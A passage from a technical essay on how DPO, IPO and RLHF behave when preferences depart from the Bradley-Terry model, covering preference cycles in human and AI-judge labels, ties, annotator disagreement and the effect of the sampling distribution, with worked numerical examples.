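If the reference policy were the small model and β were 1, the optimal policy would be the large model. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the large model's probabilities to the small model's is raised to the tenth power, so DPO greatly exaggerates the differences between the two models, including those unrelated to quality.

Conversely, if the preference probabilities fit Bradley-Terry, some pair of independent distributions would produce them, but the actual data need not have arisen that way. When annotators compare only two responses, the chosen one determines the rejected one, so the two are completely dependent. The probabilities still fit Bradley-Terry, because a misfit requires at least three responses. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences follow a single score, since the way the pairs were collected can guarantee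 the fit.

### How often real preferences fail

One explanation of preference cycles is that people compare options on several dimensions, for which Chawla and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Suppose an annotator rates response A at 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy, clarity and tone, B at 1, 3 and 2, and C at 2, 1 and 3, and decides each comparison on the dimension where the two responses differ most. Then A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on tone.

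*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cycles made in a similar way from UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for four qualities. Each pair in a cycle takes its label from a different quality. These cycles were built deliberately, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cycles are. The usual practice of averaging the four ratings first prevents cycles, because it gives each response a single score and ranking by a single score is always transitive.

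There is surprisingly little evidence on human labels. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but most of their source material is comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred comment is the one with the higher vote score, so these labels cannot form cycles either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, describes human preferences as often intransitive. Its developers treat Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation and correct or down-weight labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. Data cleaned this way will fit Bradley-Terry better than the original judgments do.

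AI judges are easier to test because they can compare every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took different chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and had a judge compare every pair within each group of three answers. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Jahan and colleagues ran a similar test on questions with at least three long answers.

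| Judge | Source | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |

A judge that chose at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing, probably because it favoured answers by their position in the prompt. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs. GPT-4-Turbo had the most cycles when the three chatbots were similar in quality. It still produced some on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias does not explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased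 the number of cycles.

Averaging over many prompts removes most of these departures from Bradley-Terry. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates among 20 chatbots, though the rates still deviated slightly from Bradley-Terry. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, a curl of about 0.19. Bradley-Terry therefore describes chatbots on a leaderboard much better than it describes single responses to one prompt, which are what DPO trains on.

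The judges in the table are old, but newer models also fail. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared the shortfall with what sampling noise around a single ordering would produce. In nearly all cases, noise did not explain the shortfall. When the wording and order were held fixed, the violations were significant for every model and task.

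One example is a true cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Inconsistency also appeared in factual comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 14B violated strong stochastic transitivity in 5.7% of triples of cities, and in 13.8% of the triples that included Denver, whose size it judged inconsistently.

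Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent orderings. A mixture did predict held-out comparisons better for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, but they acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture. They also found more than one ordering in human data on the same dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives. Much of the misfit in human labels may therefore come from pooling people who disagree, as in the example of short and long answers, rather than from people who contradict themselves.

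### Ties

Annotators often find two responses equally good, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties. Many developers avoid the problem by keeping only pairs with a clear winner. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs whose responses were similar in quality, and that the Qwen2 team used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses.

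Whether dropping ties does harm depends on how they arise, and statisticians have two standard models. In Roger Davidson's 1970 model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The odds that the first response beats the second remain γ₁/γ₂, the ratio of their strengths, so the labels left after dropping ties still follow Bradley-Terry. In P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model, annotators declare a tie when they perceive a difference smaller than some threshold. The first response then wins with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + νγ₂), where ν is 1 if there are no ties and grows with the threshold.

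The table applies the Rao-Kupper model to responses A, B and C, whose strengths are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1. It sets ν to 3, so two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Treatment of ties | Odds of A over B | Odds of B over C | Odds of A over C | Bradley-Terry requires for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Discard ties | 5.0 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Force a random choice | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

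Discarding ties exaggerates the differences between responses, and forcing a choice shrinks them. Both also break the triangle condition, though only slightly, with curls of 0.10 and −0.06. The change in scale is the larger problem here. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive it for forced choices. If the true reward difference is d, unlimited data lead Bradley-Terry to learn

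d + log [(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, and its size stays below log [(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 for ν = 3. For A against B, the true difference of 1.10 shrinks to 0.85. More annotators would not correct this shrinkage, since the derivation already assumes unlimited data.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested ties in translation and summarisation. For the translation task, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made the output worse and kept the policy closer to the reference model. With losses based on the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, policies trained on both kinds of pair performed about as well as those trained by DPO on clear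 pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary DPO, which had to treat the marginally better translation in each tied pair as the winner. But leaving ties out also caused a problem. When DPO was trained only on clear pairs at β = 0.1, its implicit reward differences on new tied pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13, so it strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, more or less at random. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3.

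### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to give exact preference probabilities. Its purpose is to find good responses, and a system that samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward would keep the same one under any increasing transformation of the true reward. They therefore drop the harder requirement of correct probabilities and ask only for *order consistency*, which means that the learned reward ranks two responses the same way as the true reward. Bradley-Terry training is one way to achieve this, and they propose another, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict for each response separately whether it won.

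The argument is persuasive for choosing the best of several samples, but weaker for DPO, whose optimal policy depends on the size of reward differences. In the earlier example with β = 1, the true scores led the policy to write A, B and C a third of the time each. Doubling the scores keeps the same order, but the policy then writes A 67% of the time, B 22% and C 11%. Developers could undo this uniform stretch by doubling β, but no single value of β would undo an uneven one, such as the distortion from ties. The order matters more as β gets smaller and the policy sharpens.

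Order consistency also requires a true reward. Sun and colleagues assume that one exists and that annotators agree with it more often when the difference in reward is larger. This assumption allows for noise curves other than the logistic one, but it rules out a rock-paper-scissors cycle. It also rules out the example with the consistent order. If response 1 is better than 2 and 2 is better than 3, the reward gap between 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between 2 and 3, yet annotators are less sure about 1 and 3. For these preferences, Bradley-Terry training can get even the order wrong. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, DPO gives response 2 a higher reward than response 1, even though 60% of annotators prefer response 1.

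## How the choice of pairs decides what DPO learns

In the example with one short answer and two long ones, DPO ranks the correct long answer (response 2) first when the long answer with a mistake (response 3) is common in the data, and the short answer (response 1) first when response 3 is rare. The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases.

To study this effect alone, suppose labels are unlimited, every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison, and training can give each response any probability. The only remaining problem is that no set of scores fits the preferences.

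### A compromise weighted by frequency

Take one pair, and let p be the probability that annotators prefer the first response. If the model predicts q instead, its average loss over many labels is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The loss is lowest when q equals p, and any other q adds

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is the KL divergence between the true and predicted chances of winning. Pukdee and colleagues average this over the whole dataset and obtain

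loss = constant + average of KL(p ‖ q) over the compared pairs.

The constant measures how unpredictable the annotators' choices are, which training cannot change. The average is over the comparison distribution, so a pair that makes up 30% of the comparisons gets 30% of the weight.

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, one set of scores brings every KL term to zero, and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, no set of scores fits every pair, and the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong. Training reduces errors on common pairs even when this increases errors on rare ones. Collecting more labels for pairs drawn the same way makes the estimate of each preference probability p more precise but does not change the weights. If the network cannot express the true reward, the weights affect its errors in a similar way even when preferences do follow Bradley-Terry.

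Two-stage RLHF has the same problem, because it optimizes the policy against a reward model that contains the same compromise. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

### What DPO gets right: average win rates

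The gradient of the loss shows which compromise the model reaches. If p(i, j) is the true probability that response i beats response j and q(i, j) is the model's prediction, the gradient pushes the score of response i up by p(i, j) · (1 − q(i, j)) and down by (1 − p(i, j)) · q(i, j), for a net push of p(i, j) − q(i, j).

Now suppose that developers draw both responses independently from the sampling distribution μ, so that i meets opponent j with probability μ(j). Training reaches its optimum when the pushes on every response cancel out:

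Σⱼ μ(j) p(i, j) = Σⱼ μ(j) q(i, j) for every response i.

The left side is the *average win rate* of response i, its chance of beating an opponent drawn from μ, where drawing i itself counts as half a win. The right side is the model's prediction of the same quantity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives this condition and proves that only one set of scores satisfies it, up to an added constant. DPO therefore reproduces every average win rate exactly, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

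Ford proved a version of this result in 1957 that does not need independent draws. However unevenly the comparisons are spread, each item's expected number of wins under the fitted Bradley-Terry model equals its actual number of wins. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* restates the theorem for DPO. The theorem requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Otherwise, some scores would go to infinity. In CoVal, a dataset of human preferences from OpenAI, 1,320 of 1,399 sets of comparisons meet this requirement.

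Under independent sampling, the condition also determines the ranking. Every response is compared with the same mix of opponents, and a higher implicit reward raises its predicted chance of beating each of them, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher implicit reward. With uniform sampling, this is the ranking given by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

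### The example worked out

In the example, 60% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, 60% prefer 1 to 3, and 90% prefer 2 to 3. If μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ are the three responses' shares of the sampling distribution, the average win rates of the first two are

response 1: 0.5μ₁ + 0.6μ₂ + 0.6μ₃
response 2: 0.4μ₁ + 0.5μ₂ + 0.9μ₃.

Because the shares sum to one, the first exceeds the second by 0.1 − 0.4μ₃. The order of the two responses therefore reverses when the share of response 3 exceeds 25%, regardless of how responses 1 and 2 divide the rest.

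Solving the optimality condition numerically gives the predictions in the next table, first for equal shares and then for shares of 45%, 45% and 10%.

| | Annotators | DPO, equal shares | DPO, response 3 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| 1 beats 3 | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| 2 beats 3 | 90% | 76% | 73% |

With equal shares, the model is wrong by 14 percentage points on every pair. It underrates response 1 against response 2 and overrates it against response 3 by the same amount, so the average win rate is correct. The excess loss is 0.032 when samples that pair a response with itself are counted. This is between the bounds of 0.002 and 0.045 from the theory of Wills and colleagues. When response 3 has a share of 10%, comparisons of response 1 with response 2 make up 69% of comparisons between different responses. The error on that pair falls to 4 points, and the errors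 on the two rarer pairs grow to 17.

The next table shows the resulting policies for a uniform reference policy, with responses 1 and 2 equally common in the data.

| Share of response 3 in the data | Response 1 (β = 1) | Response 2 (β = 1) | Response 3 (β = 1) | Response 1 (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 52% | 34% | 14% | 98% |
| 10% | 48% | 38% | 14% | 92% |
| 25% | 43% | 43% | 14% | 50% |
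| 33% | 40% | 46% | 14% | 19% |
| 60% | 29% | 57% | 13% | 0.1% |

At β = 1, the changes are moderate. At β = 0.1, the policy raises the ratio of strengths to the tenth power, so a modest change in sampling almost reverses its behaviour. When response 3 goes from 10% of the data to a third, the model goes from writing the short answer 92% of the time to writing the correct long answer 81% of the time.

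Over the same range, the policy's probability of writing response 3 hardly changes, but the ranking of responses 1 and 2 does. Response 2 beats response 3 far more often than response 1 does, so each additional copy of response 3 raises response 2 relative to response 1. A developer who drew responses from a weaker model, which makes more mistakes, could end up with a model that writes long answers even though most annotators want short ones.

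### Why only Bradley-Terry preferences escape

The optimality condition also explains why the optimal DPO policy is the same for every μ if and only if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The proof in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* has two parts.

1. Suppose preferences follow Bradley-Terry with rewards r. If the model's scores equal r, then q(i, j) = p(i, j) for every pair, so the condition holds whatever μ is. Only one set of scores can satisfy the condition, so DPO finds r every time.
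2. Suppose instead that one set of scores is optimal for every μ. Choose any two responses i and j, give each almost half of the sampling distribution, and spread a small remainder ε over the others. As ε shrinks to zero, the condition for response i reduces to p(i, j) = q(i, j). The same scores must therefore reproduce this pair exactly, and since the choice of pair was arbitrary, they must reproduce all of them. That is the Bradley-Terry model.

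The second part explains why more data does not help. As the dataset grows, DPO converges to a definite answer, but that answer depends on the sampling distribution. None of the possible answers is the true reward, because preferences of this kind don't have one. The theorem does not give the size of the effect, which can be negligible if preferences are close to Bradley-Terry.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, had already proved a parallel result for Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts Bradley-Terry scores after every game. Their theorem covers any way of choosing who plays whom. The proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect all the players. The scores can then fit every scheduled pairing exactly, and the model predicts any other pairing by adding the score differences along the chain of scheduled pairings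 that links the two players. If the true log-odds do not add up this way, two such schedules give different ratings.

Three responses give three such schedules. In the example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, these schedules lead to the following policies.

| Pairs that annotators compare | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, and 1 with 3 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
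| 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 | 57% | 38% | 4% |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 3 | 13% | 78% | 9% |

Each policy perfectly matches the annotators' comparisons. The policies would hardly change if the missing pair appeared very rarely, so it is not enough for every pair to have some chance of being compared.

The rule that DPO ranks responses by average win rate assumes that all responses face the same mix of opponents. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) warn in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that under arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can fail to recover a consistent order even when the underlying preferences are transitive. This can happen with only four responses. Suppose annotators prefer responses 1 and 2 to response 4 with probability 0.9, and prefer the lower-numbered response in every other pair with probability 0.6. These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and response 1 does at least as well as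 response 2 against every opponent. But if nearly all comparisons pair 1 with 3, 3 with 4, and 2 with 4, the fitted odds of 1 over 2 are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or one to four. Response 2 ranks higher because it is compared mostly with response 4, which it beats 90% of the time, while response 1 is compared mostly with response 3, which it beats only 60% of the time. Rules that pair responses by their scores, such as matching the best with the worst, also give different responses different opponents.

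Tang and colleagues also tested whether Bradley-Terry holds in eight large datasets, covering games such as chess, Go and tennis as well as human votes between chatbots. They fitted scores on one part of each dataset and checked whether these scores improved predictions on the other part. If Bradley-Terry holds, the fitted scores should add nothing, because the model already has a score for every player. They rejected Bradley-Terry in all eight datasets, though they had to construct the test differently for the chatbots.

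Replacing the single score with a separate win rate for every pair would remove the dependence on how often each pair appears. However, Tang and colleagues could compare the two methods on six datasets, and Elo's single scores predicted the next result better on five. The exception was a card game with 27 players and more than 4,600 games per player. Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's general success to sparse data, because when players have few games each, the noise in separate win rates outweighs the error in Bradley-Terry. Sparse data does not explain Elo's lead on the chatbot votes, which had even more data per player than the card game, but that lead was very small. Preference data for language models are far sparser than any of these datasets, typically with one comparison per response, so it is unsurprising that developers still use a single score.

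### Identity Preference Optimization

DPO's optimal policy usually has no explicit formula when Bradley-Terry fails, which makes its dependence on μ hard to see. A related method, *Identity Preference Optimization* (IPO), does have one. Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives that reward the policy for some increasing function of the probability that its response beats an opponent from μ. With the log-odds as that function, and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry, the solution is the same as DPO's. IPO uses the probability itself. It maximises

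(average win rate of the policy against μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the RLHF objective with each response's average win rate in place of its reward, so the same derivation gives the optimal policy:

π*(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · exp[(1/β) Σⱼ μ(j) p(i, j)].

In matrix notation, the exponent is Pμ/β, where P is the table of preference probabilities. The sampling distribution appears directly in the formula. Developers do not need to estimate average win rates to train with IPO. It is enough to minimise the average over preference pairs of

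(log [π_θ(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log [π_θ(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss is lowest when the difference between the two log-ratios equals a fixed target, 1/(2β), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

If every annotator prefers A to B, DPO pushes the policy towards never producing B, no matter how large β is. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid this. IPO maximises an average win rate, which cannot exceed one, so its penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. With two responses, uniform sampling and a uniform reference policy, the IPO policy produces A 62% of the time at β = 1, and the share approaches 50% as β grows.

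IPO does not assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but μ still affects what it learns. In the example with three responses and β = 0.1, IPO produces the responses 40%, 56% and 4% of the time when they have equal shares in the data. When response 3 makes up 10% of the data, the policy becomes 62%, 34% and 4%. Responses 1 and 2 swap places when response 3's share is 25%, the same threshold as under DPO, although the shift is smaller. When preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, IPO is less robust than DPO. It is still sensitive to μ, because a response's average win rate depends on its opponents even then.

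With independent sampling and a uniform reference policy, DPO and IPO both rank responses by average win rate, so they must agree on the order. An experiment by Azar and colleagues seems to contradict this. Among four responses with partly cyclic preferences, IPO ranked response 4 first at β = 0.1, while DPO ranked response 1 first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to its 99% chance of beating response 2. But under uniform sampling, response 4 has an average win rate of 69% and response 1 only 50%, so DPO's exact optimum also ranks response 4 first. The difference probably came from incomplete training or from the particular labels they sampled.

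### When the best response comes first

A response that beats every other one by majority vote is called a *Condorcet winner*. Response 1 is the Condorcet winner in the example. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that IPO cannot guarantee ranking the Condorcet winner first under any fixed sampling distribution. For every μ, the paper constructs preferences among three responses for which IPO does not rank the Condorcet winner first. As in the example, response 1 beats both others narrowly, while response 2 beats response 3 by a wide margin. With uniform sampling, the probabilities are 58% for each narrow win and 92% for the wide one.

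The paper proves its ranking results only for IPO with a uniform reference policy. They also hold for DPO with independent sampling, because DPO then ranks responses by average win rate too. With any other reference policy, the results apply to the implicit reward, not to the policy's raw probabilities.

A response that beats all the others can still rank near the bottom. Suppose response 1 beats each of nine others with probability just over one half, and among those nine, the lower-numbered response almost always wins. If nearly all draws from μ are response 10, then responses 2 to 9 have average win rates close to 100%, while response 1's is just over 50%, so response 1 ranks ninth out of ten.

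A developer who knows the preferences can choose μ to avoid this. If almost all draws from μ are the Condorcet winner, it is mostly compared with copies of itself, so its average win rate is close to one half. Every other response is mostly compared with the winner, which beats it, so its average win rate falls below one half. The paper proves that such a distribution exists whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It extends the result to preferences without one using the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. There is always a sampling distribution that ranks every member of this set above all other responses.

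The paper argues that such distributions are realistic, because people and well-trained models tend to produce good responses more often than uniform sampling would. In the example, keeping response 3 below 25% is enough. But in general, the right distribution depends on the preferences the data are supposed to reveal. The paper suggests estimating those preferences from earlier comparisons but leaves the method to future work.

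The paper proves that for some preferences with a consistent majority order, no sampling distribution that includes every response reproduces that order. The following table of preference probabilities is an example.

| | beats 2 | beats 3 | beats 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 |
| Response 2 | – | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Response 3 | – | – | 5/8 |

Here response 1 has a higher average win rate than response 2 only if the two together make up more than half of μ. Likewise, response 3 has a higher average win rate than response 4 only if those two make up more than half of μ.

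Strong stochastic transitivity rules out these reversals. In the form the paper uses, a better response wins at least as often as a worse one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high under any μ. If preferences meet this condition, developers who draw both responses independently can trust the order of the rewards even if Bradley-Terry fails. They still can't trust the sizes of the reward differences, which determine how often the policy produces each response.

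### Sampling that concentrates the policy

The choice of μ can make a policy more or less varied even when the ranking of responses stays the same. Suppose a prompt has two good responses and 98 poor ones, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry. The first good response beats the second 75% of the time, and the second beats any poor one 99% of the time. If poor responses make up 90% of the data, both good responses win nearly all their comparisons, and their average win rates differ by only 3 percentage points. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, a policy trained with IPO produces the first good response 1.4 times as often as the second. If poor responses make up 20% of the data, the two good responses are compared with each other much more often. Their average win rates then differ by 20 points, and the ratio rises to 7.5.

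*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of this for IPO, assuming strong stochastic transitivity. Under any shift in sampling towards higher-ranked responses, the gap between two responses widens if the better one's average advantage over the other is at least as large against top-ranked opponents as against all opponents, for every cutoff that defines "top-ranked". The paper shows that Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition for every pair of good responses when there are a few well-separated good responses and a long tail of much worse ones. Prompts for language models often fit this pattern, since most possible responses are poor. A policy that favours good responses also tends to produce more of them when sampled, so on-policy data can sharpen the next policy, and the effect may build up over repeated rounds.

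In this example, by contrast, DPO's implicit reward difference between the two good responses is log 3 for every μ, because the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. So sampling does not affect how concentrated the policy is. It can do so in DPO only if the preferences depart from Bradley-Terry.

For DPO, the paper proves a weaker result, which concerns weighted averages of the gaps between scores. The average over all pairs of responses falls when μ shifts slightly towards a more uniform distribution. The average over pairs that include the lowest-scoring response falls when that response's share increases slightly. Individual gaps may still grow while these averages fall, and the proof has an error term that is negligible only when all scores are far apart. The paper attributes the weaker result to the difficulty of the mathematics and reports that, in its experiments, skewed sampling widened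 DPO's gaps in a much broader range of cases than the proof covers.

The example with three responses is an exception to the paper's conclusion that sampling more of the poor responses makes a DPO policy more varied. Raising the share of response 3 from a third to 60% lowers the second weighted average by about an eighth, as the theorem predicts. But at β = 1, the probability of response 2, the policy's most common response, rises from 46% to 57%, so the policy becomes less varied. The average still falls because it gives the gap between responses 1 and 3, which shrinks, four times as much weight as the gap between responses 2 and 3, which grows.

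## Annotators who disagree and responses that are duplicated

No set of scores fitted the preferences in the example with one short answer and two long ones, because annotators wanted different things. A group's combined preferences can violate Bradley-Terry even if each annotator follows the model exactly and no two annotators hold opposite opinions.

### Why a mixed population does not fit

Suppose half of the annotators are careful. They prefer response 1 to response 2 with odds of three to one, and response 2 to response 3 with the same odds, so under Bradley-Terry they prefer 1 to 3 with odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time. The other half click at random, which also follows Bradley-Terry, with equal scores for all three responses. The pooled preference probabilities are 62.5%, 62.5% and 70%. The first two correspond to odds of five to three, so if the pooled preferences followed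 Bradley-Terry, the odds for 1 over 3 would be 25 to nine, or about 74% instead of 70%.

The misfit arises because pooling labels averages probabilities, while Bradley-Terry requires log-odds that add up along a chain of comparisons. Averaging individuals' log-odds instead would preserve the fit, and each response's score would be its average reward. The two kinds of average differ because the logistic curve is not a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

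In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, and the input to a model trained on the combined data does not include which criterion was used. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the combined model. However, the model trained on harmlessness alone predicted helpfulness labels no better than chance.

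They also trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response, where a wide range indicates disagreement in the labels. Judging responses by the bottom of the range reduced the combined model's 25% to 13%, but also lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points.

### Average win rate and average reward

Under independent sampling, DPO ranks responses by average win rate even if annotators have different preferences, because the ranking depends only on the pooled preference probabilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models with hidden context, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the result holds only if the reward function can give any response any score.

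Average win rate differs from average reward because it largely ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each person always picks the response they like better and opponents are drawn uniformly, a response's average win rate is its average percentile in people's individual rankings. Someone who finds the top response vital therefore adds as much to its win rate as someone who finds it marginally better than the next one.

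Their illustration is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, mentioning them raises average utility by 1.2 units, but four in five users would label the response that omits them as better.

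The two rankings agree if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on that distribution. Disagreement about a shared feature, such as length, breaks the independence. The rankings can differ even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair. In the example of short and long answers, if the people who want a short answer feel more strongly, response 1 can have the highest average reward and win both its majority votes. DPO still ranks response 2 first when all three responses are equally common.

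### Two worked examples

Shirali and colleagues consider two equally large groups, A and B, whose members follow Bradley-Terry with these rewards:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. In the pooled labels, however, response 1 beats response 2 49.8% of the time, which is almost a tie, because each group strongly prefers its own favourite. Comparisons with response 3 therefore settle the order. Response 1 beats it 57.5% of the time and response 2 only 52.0%, since group B minds response 1 much less than group A minds response 2. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, the average win rate of response 1 exceeds that of response 2 by

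0.0545μ₃ − 0.0042μ₁,

which changes sign when response 3 reaches a share of 3.7%. Raising its share from 2% to 4% therefore moves the top rank from response 2 to response 1.

The flip has little effect on the policy. At either share, even with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the DPO policy produces responses 1 and 2 about equally often. The disagreement is a larger problem because it has nearly erased the difference between them. With equal shares for all three responses, the DPO policy at β = 0.1 produces them 62%, 32% and 7% of the time, whereas the best policy for average reward produces response 2 more than 99% of the time. The ranking also depends on how decisive people are. Halving every reward would not change the order of the average rewards, but DPO would then rank response 2 first under equal shares.

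The second example concerns summaries of different lengths, with three equally large groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, yet it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. In each comparison, two of the three groups mildly prefer it, and they slightly outweigh the third, which strongly prefers the alternative. At β = 0.1, a model trained with DPO produces the medium summary 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% under the best policy for average reward. Shirali and colleagues call this *mediocrity promotion*.

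These pooled preferences fit Bradley-Terry exactly, because the short and long summaries tie with each other and do equally well against the medium one. DPO therefore produces the same policy whatever the sampling distribution. Even with a perfect fit and unlimited data, DPO can still rank the responses in the wrong order by average reward.

### Evidence from surveys and a language model

Shirali and colleagues looked for such cases in real data, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and those who leaned neither way or refused to say (7%). When answers were drawn uniformly for comparison, C had the highest average win rate, although it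 was only the second or third choice of every group. D had the highest average reward. A change in the sampling distribution that moved 20% of its probability was enough to change which answer had the highest average win rate.

Nobody in the survey compared two answers, so the researchers inferred rewards from the answers each group gave. They assumed the Luce-Shepard model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward. They then calculated the pairwise labels those rewards would produce, treating all members of a political group as alike. An option's average reward is the average of the logarithms of its shares in each group, so it falls sharply if one group almost never picks that option. The result shows what the theory implies for a realistic pattern of disagreement, but it isn't an observation of preference training.

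In the same calculation on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a different sampling distribution could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. A separate reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as average reward, while DPO's implicit reward did so for 67.4%. Both used labels from the same mixed population, so most of DPO's shortfall probably came from training or generalisation rather than disagreement among the groups.

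### Why anonymous labels do not reveal the average

The summary example also shows why a better algorithm cannot solve the problem. Suppose everyone in a second population is alike and gives the medium summary a reward 0.013 higher than the other two. They would also prefer it 50.3% of the time and split evenly between short and long. If each annotator labels one pair anonymously, the two populations produce the same data. But the medium summary has the lowest average reward in the first population and the highest in the second, so no method using only this data can be right about both.

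Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an impossibility result of this kind for people who always choose their favourite. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

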